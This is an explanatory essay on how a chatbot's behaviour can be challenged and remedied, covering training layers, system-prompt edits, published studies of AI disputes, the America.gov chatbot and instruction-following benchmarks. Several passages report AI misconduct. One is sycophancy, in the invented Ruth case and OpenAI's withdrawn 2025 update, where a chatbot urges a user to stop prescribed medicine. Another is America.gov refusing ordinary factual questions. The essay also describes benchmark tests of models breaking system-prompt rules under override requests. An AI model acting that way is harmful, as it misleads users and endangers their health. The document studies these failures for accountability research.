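# What a successful challenge to a chatbot's behavior can change: fixes, their side effects, and redress

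## Background: where a chatbot's behavior comes from and what a remedy can be

A chatbot is a program that replies to people in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots sometimes cause harm, for example by misstating a refund policy or giving weight-loss tips to someone with an eating disorder. Users complain, newspapers report the harm, and occasionally a family sues. Some of these challenges succeed, meaning that the provider, or a court or regulator with power over it, accepts that the behavior should change or should never have happened. The provider is the company that trains the model or runs the chatbot and can change it.

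A successful challenge to a chatbot's behavior should lead to a remedy, which is anything the provider or an authority does in response, such as a reworded instruction, a new filter, a retrained model, a court order, or a payment. Redress is the part of the remedy that goes to someone the chatbot has already harmed. Much scholarship on contestable AI relies on revisability, the assumption that someone can change a wrong decision in time, without new damage, and undo its effects on the person who complained. Whether that assumption holds for chatbots depends first on where their behavior comes from.

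### The layers behind an answer

The deepest layer is the trained model. Once a model has learned to predict text, the provider shapes how it behaves as an assistant through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes this process. The company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's written rules and whether users like it. Nobody specifies the final behavior. It depends on all the signals and their weights, so adding a signal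 can change behavior that nobody meant to change.

Providers also publish rules for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), first published in 2024, ranks instructions by their source in a "chain of command." Hard rules, mostly prohibitions, apply to everyone. Defaults are best guesses at what people want when nobody has told the model otherwise, and developers and users can override them. So if a company responds to a complaint by adding a default, a developer building on the same model may be able to switch it off.

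The counterpart for Claude is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). In *Claude's new constitution*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that a user, Richard Weiss, had got Claude Opus 4.5 to produce much the same text before Anthropic published it. The text was not in a system prompt, and Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that it was part of the training. The constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), over ten times the length of the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for Opus 4.5. Anthropic says that some of its specialized models do not fully fit the constitution, so a change to the text would not automatically apply to every model the company runs.

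The system prompt is a much shorter text that the provider places before every conversation to instruct the model. Editing it does not change the model itself. Separate programs run around the model, including classifiers, which score messages or answers and block or reroute those above a threshold. The product also has features such as memory, which carries facts about a user from one conversation into the next. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers that matter, and notes that the Model Spec covers only the model, not the whole product.

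Finally, a chatbot's behavior depends on the version of the model behind it. ChatGPT is a product, and the model it runs on changes. OpenAI made five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about a year, and it tests candidate versions on a small number of users before each release. Two people asking the same question on the same afternoon may therefore get answers from different models.

### An invented case

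Ruth takes a daily tablet for epilepsy that makes her slow and tired. Over several evenings she tells a chatbot this and says that her doctor never listens. The chatbot agrees with her, praises her for trusting her own body and encourages her to stop the tablets. She stops, and a week later she has a seizure at work. She is not allowed to drive for six months. She sends the transcript to the company that runs the chatbot, and the company agrees that the chatbot was wrong.

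Ruth has won, but the transcript does not show which layer failed. The company may have trained the model on a reward signal, built from thumbs-up clicks, that favored agreement. Someone may have added a line asking for warmth to the system prompt for unrelated reasons. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may have made it more agreeable; OpenAI reported that in some cases memory worsened sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A classifier may have been designed to detect overdoses and suicide, so that a sentence about giving up a tablet scored far below its threshold. The written rules may have favored deferring to adults' choices about their own bodies, and the model may have learned to follow them. Ruth may even have been one of the few people testing a candidate model that the company then dropped.

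Each of these faults needs a change in a different place. A root-cause fix alters the training data, rewards or code that produced the behavior. A change elsewhere may still stop the bad answers, at least for a while, but it is a mitigation, because it suppresses the behavior without removing its cause.

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows that the rule against a behavior, the cause of the behavior and the first fix can each be in a different layer. The updated model began to validate users' doubts and urge impulsive actions, which is close to what Ruth experienced. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the rule did not need correcting. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to post-training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. The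 company first changed the system prompt, then went back to the previous version of the model. Its explanation of the cause was tentative even with full access to its own training records, and a complainant has only a transcript.

### A changed rule is not yet changed behavior

Companies that publish rules for their models acknowledge that the models do not always follow them. OpenAI stated in its October 2025 Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document, and repeated this in March 2026 with four reasons. Training may lag behind the text, which OpenAI tries to keep zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior. Training can also accidentally teach behavior that contradicts the text. It does not cover every situation that arises among so many users. Finally, a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in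 new situations.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, and revised the Model Spec on August 18. One revision clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. That guidance is relevant to a user who is convinced that she no longer needs her medicine, but editing it did not retrain GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already answering users.

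OpenAI tried to measure the gap in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) by testing its models on 596 short conversations, each aimed at one of 225 specific points in the rules. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer passed only if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent.

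Guo and Wolfe did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise in real use, so this result does not mean that one answer in nine is bad. Part of the improvement comes from the older models having been trained on older rules. The test conversations are also simple and short. Ruth's stretched over several evenings and grew more lopsided as it went, so we can learn little from these percentages about cases like hers. Still, even the best-scoring model did not follow a good many of the clauses OpenAI had written.

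### What winning could mean

If Ruth's challenge succeeds, she might receive money, an apology, or some help in getting her life back to where it was. The company could also change the chatbot so that it doesn't encourage other users to stop taking their prescribed medicines, and make the sentence about medicines in its written rule clearer. One decision by the company may not do all of these things.

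The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people will accept the authority of AI systems only if they can get an impartial review of what those systems do, with remedies that fix both outcomes and rules. In a benefits office, those two remedies are mostly enough, since officials apply the amended rule to the next applicant. A chatbot does not apply its rulebook in that way. The company could pay Ruth and amend the text, as Abiri's argument requires, and the chatbot could still give the next person with epilepsy the same encouragement. The chatbot's behavior therefore has to count as a separate thing to fix, alongside outcomes and rules.

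Human rights practice supplies a standard list of remedies. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed that June, describe the duties of states and the responsibilities of companies when business activity harms people. Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide for remediation or cooperate in it. The commentary on Principle 25 lists the forms a remedy may take: apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, financial or non-financial compensation, punitive sanctions such as fines, and the prevention of further harm through injunctions or guarantees of non-repetition. We can use this list without deciding whether bad medical advice violates a human right. Under the commentary on Principle 29, a company's own complaint channel should take up legitimate concerns that fall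 short of an alleged human rights abuse.

A company can prevent a chatbot from repeating a behavior by repairing the system, withdrawing it, or changing the policy that governs it. Counting these three kinds of prevention separately gives six kinds of remedy in total.

| Remedy | What it could be in Ruth's case | Direction | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Restoring her earlier position, as far as anyone can | Back | Ruth |
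| Compensation | Money for lost wages, travel and treatment | Back | Ruth |
| Acknowledgment | An apology and an honest account of what went wrong | Back | Ruth, and the public if the company publishes it |
| Repair of the system | A new system prompt, classifier or round of training | Forward | Later users |
| Withdrawal | Removing the model version, or ending conversations about medicines | Forward | All users, including those whom the feature helped |
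| Policy change | A new clause in the company's rules, or a new law | Forward | Later users, once practice follows the text |

Rehabilitation, such as medical care after the seizure, can be grouped with compensation. Fines are harder to classify because, although they punish the company and may deter it, the money generally goes to the state.

The restitution row is nearly empty because the chance to put everything right came before the seizure. If the company had caught the chatbot's answer and written to Ruth in the week between the two, she might have gone back to her tablets with nothing lost. Under the United Nations' Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe and with those that delay would make irremediable. There may still be time to reach other people who received similar advice and have not yet come to harm. Because they are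 neither the complainant nor future users, a fix to the chatbot's future answers does nothing for them unless the company also looks for them.

Guarantees of non-repetition work little better. A factory can dismantle the machine that injured a worker, but a provider that concedes, as OpenAI does, that no training covers every situation cannot honestly promise that a behavior will never return. It can promise to make the behavior rarer and to keep testing for it.

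### What 43 disputes ended in

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, by Pi, Lichner and colleagues, gives evidence on which of these remedies people get. It follows 43 disputes over AI systems from the opening demand to the outcome, and was presented in June 2026 at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Most of the systems were not chatbots. They include a formula that cut home-care hours in Arkansas, police facial recognition, and the algorithm that marked down British school-leavers in 2020.

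Pi and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and got 296 results. They also drew on news coverage and two earlier academic collections, of 40 and 48 cases. After filtering and removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept a dispute only if identifiable people had taken concrete action and made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, which ruled out manifestos, scholarly critiques and general online discussion. They added cases until they learned nothing new from them, a common stopping rule in qualitative research, and ended with 43.

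For each case they collected press reports, official statements, regulators' findings and legal documents. One researcher coded all 43 cases and drew up detailed timelines. Two others each coded half and compared their results with the first researcher's. They disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the second coder had found sources that the first had missed. The three resolved these disagreements by gathering the missing evidence and discussing it until they agreed.

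They sorted the outcomes into four levels. Individual outcomes are restitution and compensation. At the system level, an institution repairs or abandons the AI system. Structural outcomes are changes beyond that system, in law, company policy or the way an organization runs a service. Minimal or unresolved outcomes include symbolic statements, surface adjustments and disputes that are still open. One case can have outcomes at several levels, and cases don't regularly progress from the individual level upward.

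Pi and colleagues found that broad changes can happen without any remedy for the people harmed, which they call somewhat counterintuitive. Their example is Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. After press scrutiny and pressure from regulators, it restricted minors' access to open-ended chats before any of the lawsuits brought by families was resolved. The codes in the study's case list suggest that this is the usual pattern. Of the 43 cases, seven have a code for restitution or compensation. Twenty-one have a code for repair or abandonment of the system, and 16 of those have no code for individual relief. But several of the 16 had no injured individual to pay, as when Apple gave up a plan to scan photos on people's devices. The researchers also elsewhere describe one of the seven, a wage dispute at McDonald's, as still in progress.

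Four of the cases concern chatbots. Air Canada had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare, and it updated the system. The US National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot Tessa within about a month of replacing a human helpline with it, after users showed that it gave harmful advice. In South Korea, Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee Luda over hate speech and the use of personal data without consent. All four providers, including Character.AI, changed or withdrew something, but the coders recorded money or restitution for the person who complained only in Air Canada's case.

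Pi and colleagues use five factors to explain why challengers get different kinds of results: how clearly people can trace the harm to someone, how much coalition support and publicity the challengers have, how burdensome compliance would be for the institution and whether it has an alternative at hand, whether anyone can enforce a decision, and how the challengers frame the problem. Challengers tend to get individual relief when the harm is clear and the victim identifiable. They get changes to a system more easily when publicity is strong and a substitute is ready. Strength in one factor does not make up for the lack of another. The factors' relative importance also shifts during a dispute, with tracing the harm decisive early on and enforcement mattering most after the challengers have won.

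That shift explains the study's other main finding, that wins are often partial or reversible. People on Medicaid in Idaho sued in 2012 over a secret formula that set their care budgets, and a 2017 settlement required the state to replace it. In March 2025 a court held the state health department in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to supervise compliance, but the work was still unfinished in 2026. Amazon appealed a French fine for intrusive monitoring of warehouse workers and continued the monitoring during the appeal. San Francisco banned government use of facial recognition in 2019, but its voters loosened oversight of police surveillance tools in 2024. Scatter Lab released a new version of Lee Luda in 2022, so even a withdrawal may be temporary. Pi and colleagues advise challengers to treat enforcement as a separate stage, with its own monitoring and pressure.

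These results may not fully carry over to Ruth. The researchers worked from public sources, which they acknowledge favor high-profile incidents. Publicity is also one of their five factors, so a sample of publicized disputes probably overstates how often a challenge changes anything. One of the academic collections they used was a study of why organizations abandon algorithms, which must have raised the number of withdrawals. Since they chose cases for variety and depth, the proportions among the 43 can't be used to estimate anyone's odds. They were least likely to find challengers like Ruth, who write to customer support with a transcript and have no newspaper or advocacy group behind them.

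Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for compensation in a larger study, *What Comes After Harm?*, which shares a co-author with the study of the 43 disputes. They used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to sort 1,060 incidents from another public repository by what happened afterward, and it matched human coders on 87 percent of the actions in a sample of 200 incidents. The party responsible for the harm made a public statement in 51 percent of the incidents. Design changes followed in 11 percent, compensation in 6 percent, and the end of a product or feature in 4 percent. These shares include incidents that nobody successfully challenged, so they understate what a successful challenger can expect. Both studies also depend on public reports, so they will usually miss a private refund to one user or an unannounced edit to a system prompt.

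## What contestability frameworks assume about revision

Most scholars who write about contestable AI have in mind an office that decides about one person at a time, such as a welfare agency, a bank or an employer. They call a system contestable if the people it affects can challenge what it did and get an answer from someone with the power to change it. Their idea of revision comes from those offices, and much of their work predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

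### A refused benefit

Suppose a city council uses a program to assess applications for housing support. The program rejects Tomas's application because it counted his brother's wages as household income. The council sends him the result, the reason and a deadline for appealing. He replies with a lease showing that his brother lives elsewhere. An official deletes the wrong entry and runs the assessment again. The council grants the support and pays him for the two months he went without.

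This works because of several facts about benefits offices that people there can take for granted. The file shows which entry led to the refusal, and the official can change that entry without affecting anyone else's claim. Tomas lost money, which the council can pay back. If twenty other tenants make the same complaint, the council can rewrite the rule about relatives' wages, and the program will apply the new rule to the next applicant. Even here, the back payment won't return Tomas's apartment if he lost it during those two months.

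Laws that let people contest things tend to deal with a single item that the challenger can point to and the company can remove, restore or recalculate without changing anything else. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since May 2018, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions about them, and a Brazilian law of 2018 lets them ask for a review. American cardholders can dispute a charge on their bill under the Fair Credit Billing Act. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can ask a website to take down an infringing file.

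### How the frameworks describe a successful challenge

The phrase "contestability by design" comes from work on the European right to human intervention. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) identifies two problems with that right. It is unclear whether the right covers only decisions that no human took part in or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. The right is also hard to use. People often lack the information they need, and the human who steps in may have biases and limits that make the outcome worse. Almada concludes that the law can protect people only if designers make contestation a requirement at each stage of a system's life, rather than adding it at the end.

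Scope is already a problem in applying the law to chatbots, because the law is meant for decisions that someone else makes about a person. A chatbot influenced Ruth's decision to stop taking her epilepsy tablets, but she made that decision herself.

Design researchers have since turned the principle into things an organization can build, including controls for overriding a result, explanations of how the system reached it, a channel for requesting human review, and records that outsiders can inspect. The records should capture the state of the model, the inputs, and the rules in force when the system produced the result. The reviewer must have the authority and the ability to change the result. An organization can also check its decisions against a second program run by someone else and send any disagreements to a human. Some researchers also say that a successful challenger should get a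 new decision, compensation, or a reversal.

The most exact account is a formal one. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, describe an AI system $\mathcal{A}$ that takes an input $x$ and produces a decision $d$. A function $\mathcal{E}$ turns the decision into an explanation $r$ that people can understand, and a set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the actions open to anyone who wants to challenge it. Their definition has two main parts. One concerns explanations: every decision must come with an explanation that every affected person could act on, given that person's capabilities. The other concerns the system. With the explanation left out for brevity, it comes down to this:

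$$\forall s\ \ \exists x, c:\quad \phi(c, \mathcal{A}(x), \mathcal{A})$$

Here $s$ is an affected person, $x$ is an input, $c$ is a challenge from the set of actions $\mathcal{C}$, and $\phi$ is true when $c$ succeeds. A challenge succeeds when either someone corrects $d$ at once or the system as a whole adapts, for example through a model update, a revision of the data or the start of an audit.

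This requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because each affected person needs only one input whose decision they could challenge successfully. A system could therefore pass while most of its errors stood. Moreira and colleagues partly make up for this by adding a third quantity, the success rate of whichever person or group fares worst, and combining all three into a weighted sum. But they still define success with the same function $\phi$, which depends on the challenge, the decision and the system. It has no term for how long the correction took, what else changed along with it, or what happened to the challenger in the meantime. Starting an audit counts as a success even if the audit leads to nothing.

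Moreira and colleagues also offer a score from 0 to 1 that rates real systems on eight properties. Explainability has the largest weight, 0.30. Updating in response to challenges has a weight of 0.10, so a system that never did so could still score 0.90. In their main worked example, a hospital program that reads chest X-rays scores 0.551, although patients have no formal way to appeal and the hospital does not systematically use clinicians' objections to improve the model. The score mostly measures how well people can understand a system and object to it. Their other two examples are credit scoring and news recommendation, so none of the three is a chatbot.

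Health policy has an older account of revision. In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed "accountability for reasonableness" as a test for insurers and public health systems that must refuse some treatments to afford others. The test has four conditions. Decision-makers must publish their decisions and reasons. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. People must be able to challenge a decision, and the institution must be willing to revise its policies when new evidence or arguments appear. Finally, someone must enforce the other three conditions.

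The revision-and-appeals condition covers new evidence as well as mistakes. An insurer that was right to refuse a drug in March may have to change its policy in June because a new trial has come out. The condition also depends on the duty to publish reasons, since a patient can't argue with an unexplained refusal.

### Five premises

A challenger who wins under any of these accounts gets what Tomas got only if five things are true. The scholars state some of them and imply the others.

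1. There is an identifiable decision or rule to overturn. Moreira and colleagues build this into their definition. Almada's question about scope is a question about which decisions the right covers. Daniels and Sabin state it for policies as well as for single refusals.

2. The provider can change that thing specifically. Moreira and colleagues state this for a single decision. Where the whole system adapts instead, they only imply that the adaptation reaches the behavior the challenger complained about. Daniels and Sabin could take it for granted, because an insurer that rewrites a coverage policy knows which sentence it has rewritten.

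3. The change comes in time. Moreira and colleagues include timely intervention among their criteria, and they list speed as a limit: nobody can challenge a trading program or an autonomous weapon in the instant before it acts. Their examples concern machines that are faster than people. They do not discuss remedies that arrive months late. Daniels and Sabin imply the premise, since an appeal is of no use to a patient who dies waiting for the result.

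4. The change holds and does not damage other behavior. This is the least visible of the five. Moreira and colleagues' definition has no place for it, and Daniels and Sabin's condition does not mention it. Almada comes closest to questioning it, with the warning that a human intervention may itself make an outcome worse, but that warning concerns the case under review and not the system's other answers.

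5. Someone can undo the effect on the challenger. Moreira and colleagues include seeking redress in their general description of contestability, but their formal test of success stops at the decision or the system. The researchers who list a new decision, compensation and reversal as alternatives come closer to stating it. By including compensation they also concede that reversal isn't always possible.

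Premise 4, that a change holds and does no other damage, is easy to leave unstated because it is almost automatically true in a benefits office, where correcting Tomas's income cannot alter his neighbor's. In a chatbot, one model produces all the answers, so a change meant for some of them may affect the rest.

A common proposal is to feed people's objections back into the system through reinforcement learning, so that a successful challenge changes what the system is rewarded for. That might suit a credit-scoring program with a narrow task. But OpenAI suspected that users' ratings, another form of feedback, helped make ChatGPT flatter people in April 2025. A thumbs-up is much cruder than a reasoned objection, so training on objections might work better, but designers would still have to check what else it changed.

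### Safeguards that do not depend on revision

Defenders of these frameworks could fairly answer that the five premises describe only the last resort. Almada argues that contestation has to begin long before anyone complains. Design researchers ask organizations to assess a system's likely effects before building it and again whenever they plan a change. They want the people it will affect to help choose its data and rules, through representative samples or advocacy groups when there are too many to consult. They also want testing before release, monitoring afterward for unfair results, and outside inspectors who can examine material that a company will not publish. American policy proposals have also mostly relied on audits and impact assessments of whole systems rather than an individual right of appeal.

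The frameworks also allow for collective challenges. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that individual grievances may not address a systemic harm unless someone aggregates them. One of their three purposes for contestability is to find a system's blind spots by analyzing patterns in the challenges. Other researchers want groups to be able to demand explanations together and organizations to publicize appeals so that people can find others in the same position.

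Collective challenges suit chatbots better than individual appeals because a thousand transcripts might show which layer of a chatbot failed, while a single transcript cannot. If bad advice appeared only under one version of the model, or only in conversations where the memory feature was on, the complainants could tell the provider where to look.

This answer is good as far as preventing harm goes. Fewer people would need a remedy if providers did all of it, and the earlier a provider catches a fault, the less it matters whether someone can undo the consequences. Providers already do some of it. OpenAI, for example, runs trials of candidate models. How well the rest would work is harder to judge, because researchers have put few of these proposals into practice.

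Prevention still relies on two of the premises. If monitoring reveals that a chatbot is encouraging people to give up prescribed medicines, the provider can act without waiting for a complaint, but it must still be able to change that behavior specifically and without damaging other behavior. Anyone the monitoring missed also still needs redress, which testing the next model more carefully will not provide.

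### Revisable but not contestable: the case of America.gov

A system is revisable if somebody can change how it behaves. It is contestable if the people affected can make those who control it answer a challenge and give reasons. Neither property guarantees the other. A provider may answer a complaint with a full explanation, accept that the chatbot was wrong, and still be unable to stop the behavior reliably. Other chatbots can be changed by those who control them, but the people affected can't make them answer a challenge, and the US government's new chatbot is probably an example.

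President Donald Trump launched America.gov on September 29, 2026. For now the site is a chatbot that answers questions from official government sources, using Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Some of its answers contradicted the president. When Associated Press reporters asked about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, the chatbot answered that official sources showed no fraud widespread enough to have changed the outcome. The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch, according to their report, ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). Asked again about the election, the chatbot replied that it could not answer "political questions." It gave the same reply when the reporters asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felony charges.

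The chatbot's refusals were temporary and extended beyond elections. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, a newsletter report, Judd Legum (2026) described asking it about grocery prices. On Tuesday morning, it used official statistics to contradict Trump's claim that prices had fallen sharply. By the afternoon it refused the question, and by the evening it was answering such questions again.

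On Wednesday, the chatbot's answers depended on who asked. Avery Lotz reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Axios, 2026) that at about 9:15 a.m. it refused to answer Lotz's questions about the election, the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and Barack Obama's birthplace. When a colleague in Arkansas asked who had won in 2020, it correctly answered that Joe Biden had, by 306 electoral votes to 232. By the time Axios published the article that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers like the original ones.

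Reports even differed on which subjects the chatbot refused to discuss. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) relays a Wednesday report by CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale that the chatbot would no longer answer a question about inflation that it had answered the day before. But Agence France-Presse, in a report that ran as The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), found that on that same day the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim about the "worst inflation" ever and refused only the agency's question about election fraud.

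Nobody outside the government has established why the answers changed, but several headlines went further than the evidence. Fortune published the Associated Press story as *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert, 2026), and the rest of the headline says the White House made the chatbot stop answering. The story does not identify who changed the answers or how. Agence France-Presse reported that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The White House responded that it would continue to update the site with accurate and reliable information, which neither confirms nor denies an edit. The General Services Administration, a federal agency, did not immediately reply when Axios asked about the chatbot's guardrails.

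If someone did make a change, it could have been in the system prompt or in a filter around the models. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, gave Axios some innocent explanations. A question about an election might be so close to the edge of what the model treats as political that it answers one time and refuses the next. Gemini and Grok might also handle the same question differently. The site can also store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours, so one chance refusal could be repeated and look to reporters like a new rule.

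The timing still suggests a deliberate change, since refusals appeared within hours and only on the subjects that had embarrassed the president. But the original answers came back twice in two days, which is odd if officials wanted to suppress them. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, thought that chance might explain the pattern, but that the guardrails might also be aligning the answers with what the president or his party wants. The published tests cannot show which explanation is right. A record of the prompt, model and filters in force at 9:15 on Wednesday morning probably could, and design researchers ask organizations to keep such records.

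Whatever the cause, people who relied on the site had no procedure for challenging the change. If officials edited the chatbot, they did so quickly and without giving a public reason, so the edit would fail Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition even before the question of an appeal arose. Anyone who wanted the Tuesday morning answers back could post screenshots, as Senator Adam Schiff had done when the chatbot contradicted Trump, or call a reporter, but neither obliges an official to respond. The edit would also have been a poor one, because a rule aimed at elections would have removed answers about grocery prices too, a subject on which the government publishes its own statistics.

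If instead nobody changed anything, citizens were worse off in one respect, because they had no decision to contest. Two people could ask their government the same question on the same morning, and one would get an answer while the other got a refusal that no official had chosen.

The government plans a new version of America.gov for early 2027, where people will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals, including enrollment in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. If an official wrongly refuses an enrollment, there will be a file to reopen, as in Tomas's case, but if someone never applies because the chatbot gave wrong advice, there will be at most a transcript.

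## Changing the system prompt

If someone in the government did edit America.gov in those hours, the system prompt would have been an easy place to do it, because it is ordinary text that anyone with permission can rewrite.

### What an edit changes

Suppose the company accepts Ruth's complaint. An employee adds a line to the system prompt telling the model never to encourage anyone to stop a prescribed medicine, and to suggest that they talk to the person who prescribed it. The company tries the line on some sample conversations and copies the new prompt to its servers. From then on, whenever someone starts a conversation, the software places it before their first message. The model processes the system prompt and the conversation so far, including the latest message, as one text and produces its reply from all of it. Its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, don't change.

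Changing the system prompt is the fastest remedy because nobody has to collect examples, run training or test a new model on everything the old one could do. If a new line causes trouble, the company can delete it just as quickly. OpenAI's first response to ChatGPT's flattery, on April 27, 2025, was to edit the system prompt.

Changing the system prompt usually only mitigates the problem. If training on thumbs-up clicks made the chatbot too agreeable, it is still too agreeable after the edit. The new line covers medicines, so the chatbot may still praise a user who says she is giving up therapy. The behavior can also return wherever the prompt is absent. Developers who build products directly on the model write their own system prompts instead of receiving the chatbot's. A pharmacy's app running on the same model could go on telling people to trust their bodies, and its makers might never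 hear about Ruth's complaint.

Editing the system prompt fixes the root cause if the prompt caused the behavior. Whether or not it did, a new instruction only helps if the model follows it.

### How many instructions a model can follow

When a company adds a new line to its system prompt, the prompt already contains many others. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68 percent of them, and models tended to favor earlier instructions.

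Models have since become much better at this task. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a repeat of the test by Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI systems. Arize first reproduced the old results on three of the original models. The 2026 models included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. When the prompt listed 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of them and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half.

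Instructions to include a word are easier to follow than rules that govern a whole answer, because the model only has to write the word once. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), models had to write an essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five were always present: a word-count range, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and no exclamation marks. The rest named words to use or avoid. A program checked every rule, and the table gives the percentage of essays that broke none.

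| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

An essay fails if it breaks a single rule, so these scores look worse than the models' compliance with any one rule. If a model follows each rule 95 percent of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all the rules about 60 percent of the time when there are ten and less than 2 percent of the time when there are eighty.

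In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) found that failures to follow different rules are close to independent. The test gave 15 models between one and twelve rules at a time, drawn from 36 kinds, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, followed all its rules less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three rules or fewer. Compliance with each rule also dropped, on average to about 92 percent of its previous level with every rule added. A company that adds a rule to its system prompt to fix a problem may therefore slightly weaken compliance with the existing ones, a small example of the side effects that contestability frameworks leave out.

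So the same model could fit nearly 5,000 specified words into a report and fail to follow seven mixed rules. Vasileva found that with each added rule, compliance with structural rules, such as sentence counts, falls by twice as large a share of its starting level as compliance with rules about words. A line about medicines resembles neither kind and applies to only a few of the chatbot's conversations, so these percentages do not show how often the chatbot would break it. They do show that a good score on one kind of instruction is a poor guide to how well a model follows another.

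Some instructions also conflict. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, including one to answer in JSON, a rigid data format. It followed that one and consequently broke four others, such as a rule to write everything in lowercase, and nothing alerted the user. Given 20 randomly chosen instructions at once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60 percent of them and GPT-5-mini 20 percent, though both followed about 96 percent of instructions given alone.

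Anand and Chattaraj blame much of the decline on conflicts between pairs of instructions, which seems to contradict Vasileva. The results may differ because Vasileva excluded combinations that no answer could satisfy, while Anand and Chattaraj kept them, since nobody screens real prompts that way. A company adding a line in a hurry is closer to Anand and Chattaraj's setup. Having another model rewrite the instructions as an ordered checklist, with notes on which rule takes priority in a conflict, raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11 percentage points but made no reliable difference to Sonnet's.

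### Users who push back and conversations that go on

Users sometimes ask for something the system prompt forbids. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a study by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, reports that 32 model configurations followed the system prompt in 84.6 percent of such cases on average. GPT-5.4 did so in 98.3 percent and one Qwen 3 model in only 60.4 percent.

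When the system prompt simply stated a rule, models kept to it 78.3 percent of the time against a direct request to break it, compared with 93.2 percent when added clauses told them to ignore attempts at an override. The models were best at rules about which topics to discuss and what stance to take, averaging 93.8 percent. Those rules are the closest to Ruth's line, so a company could reasonably expect a well-written version of it to work most of the time.

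However, each of these tests had a single user message. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a lasting rule at the start of a conversation and checked it at five points up to turn 12. At each point they made two copies of the conversation, then asked the next ordinary question in one and asked the model to state the rule in the other. Six of the models were fairly stable, and the average score fell only from 90.9 percent at turn 3 to 90.0 percent at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 62.4 percent overall.

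In 88.6 percent of the failures, the model could still state the rule it had just broken. So a user who asks the chatbot for its instructions learns little about whether the company has fixed it.

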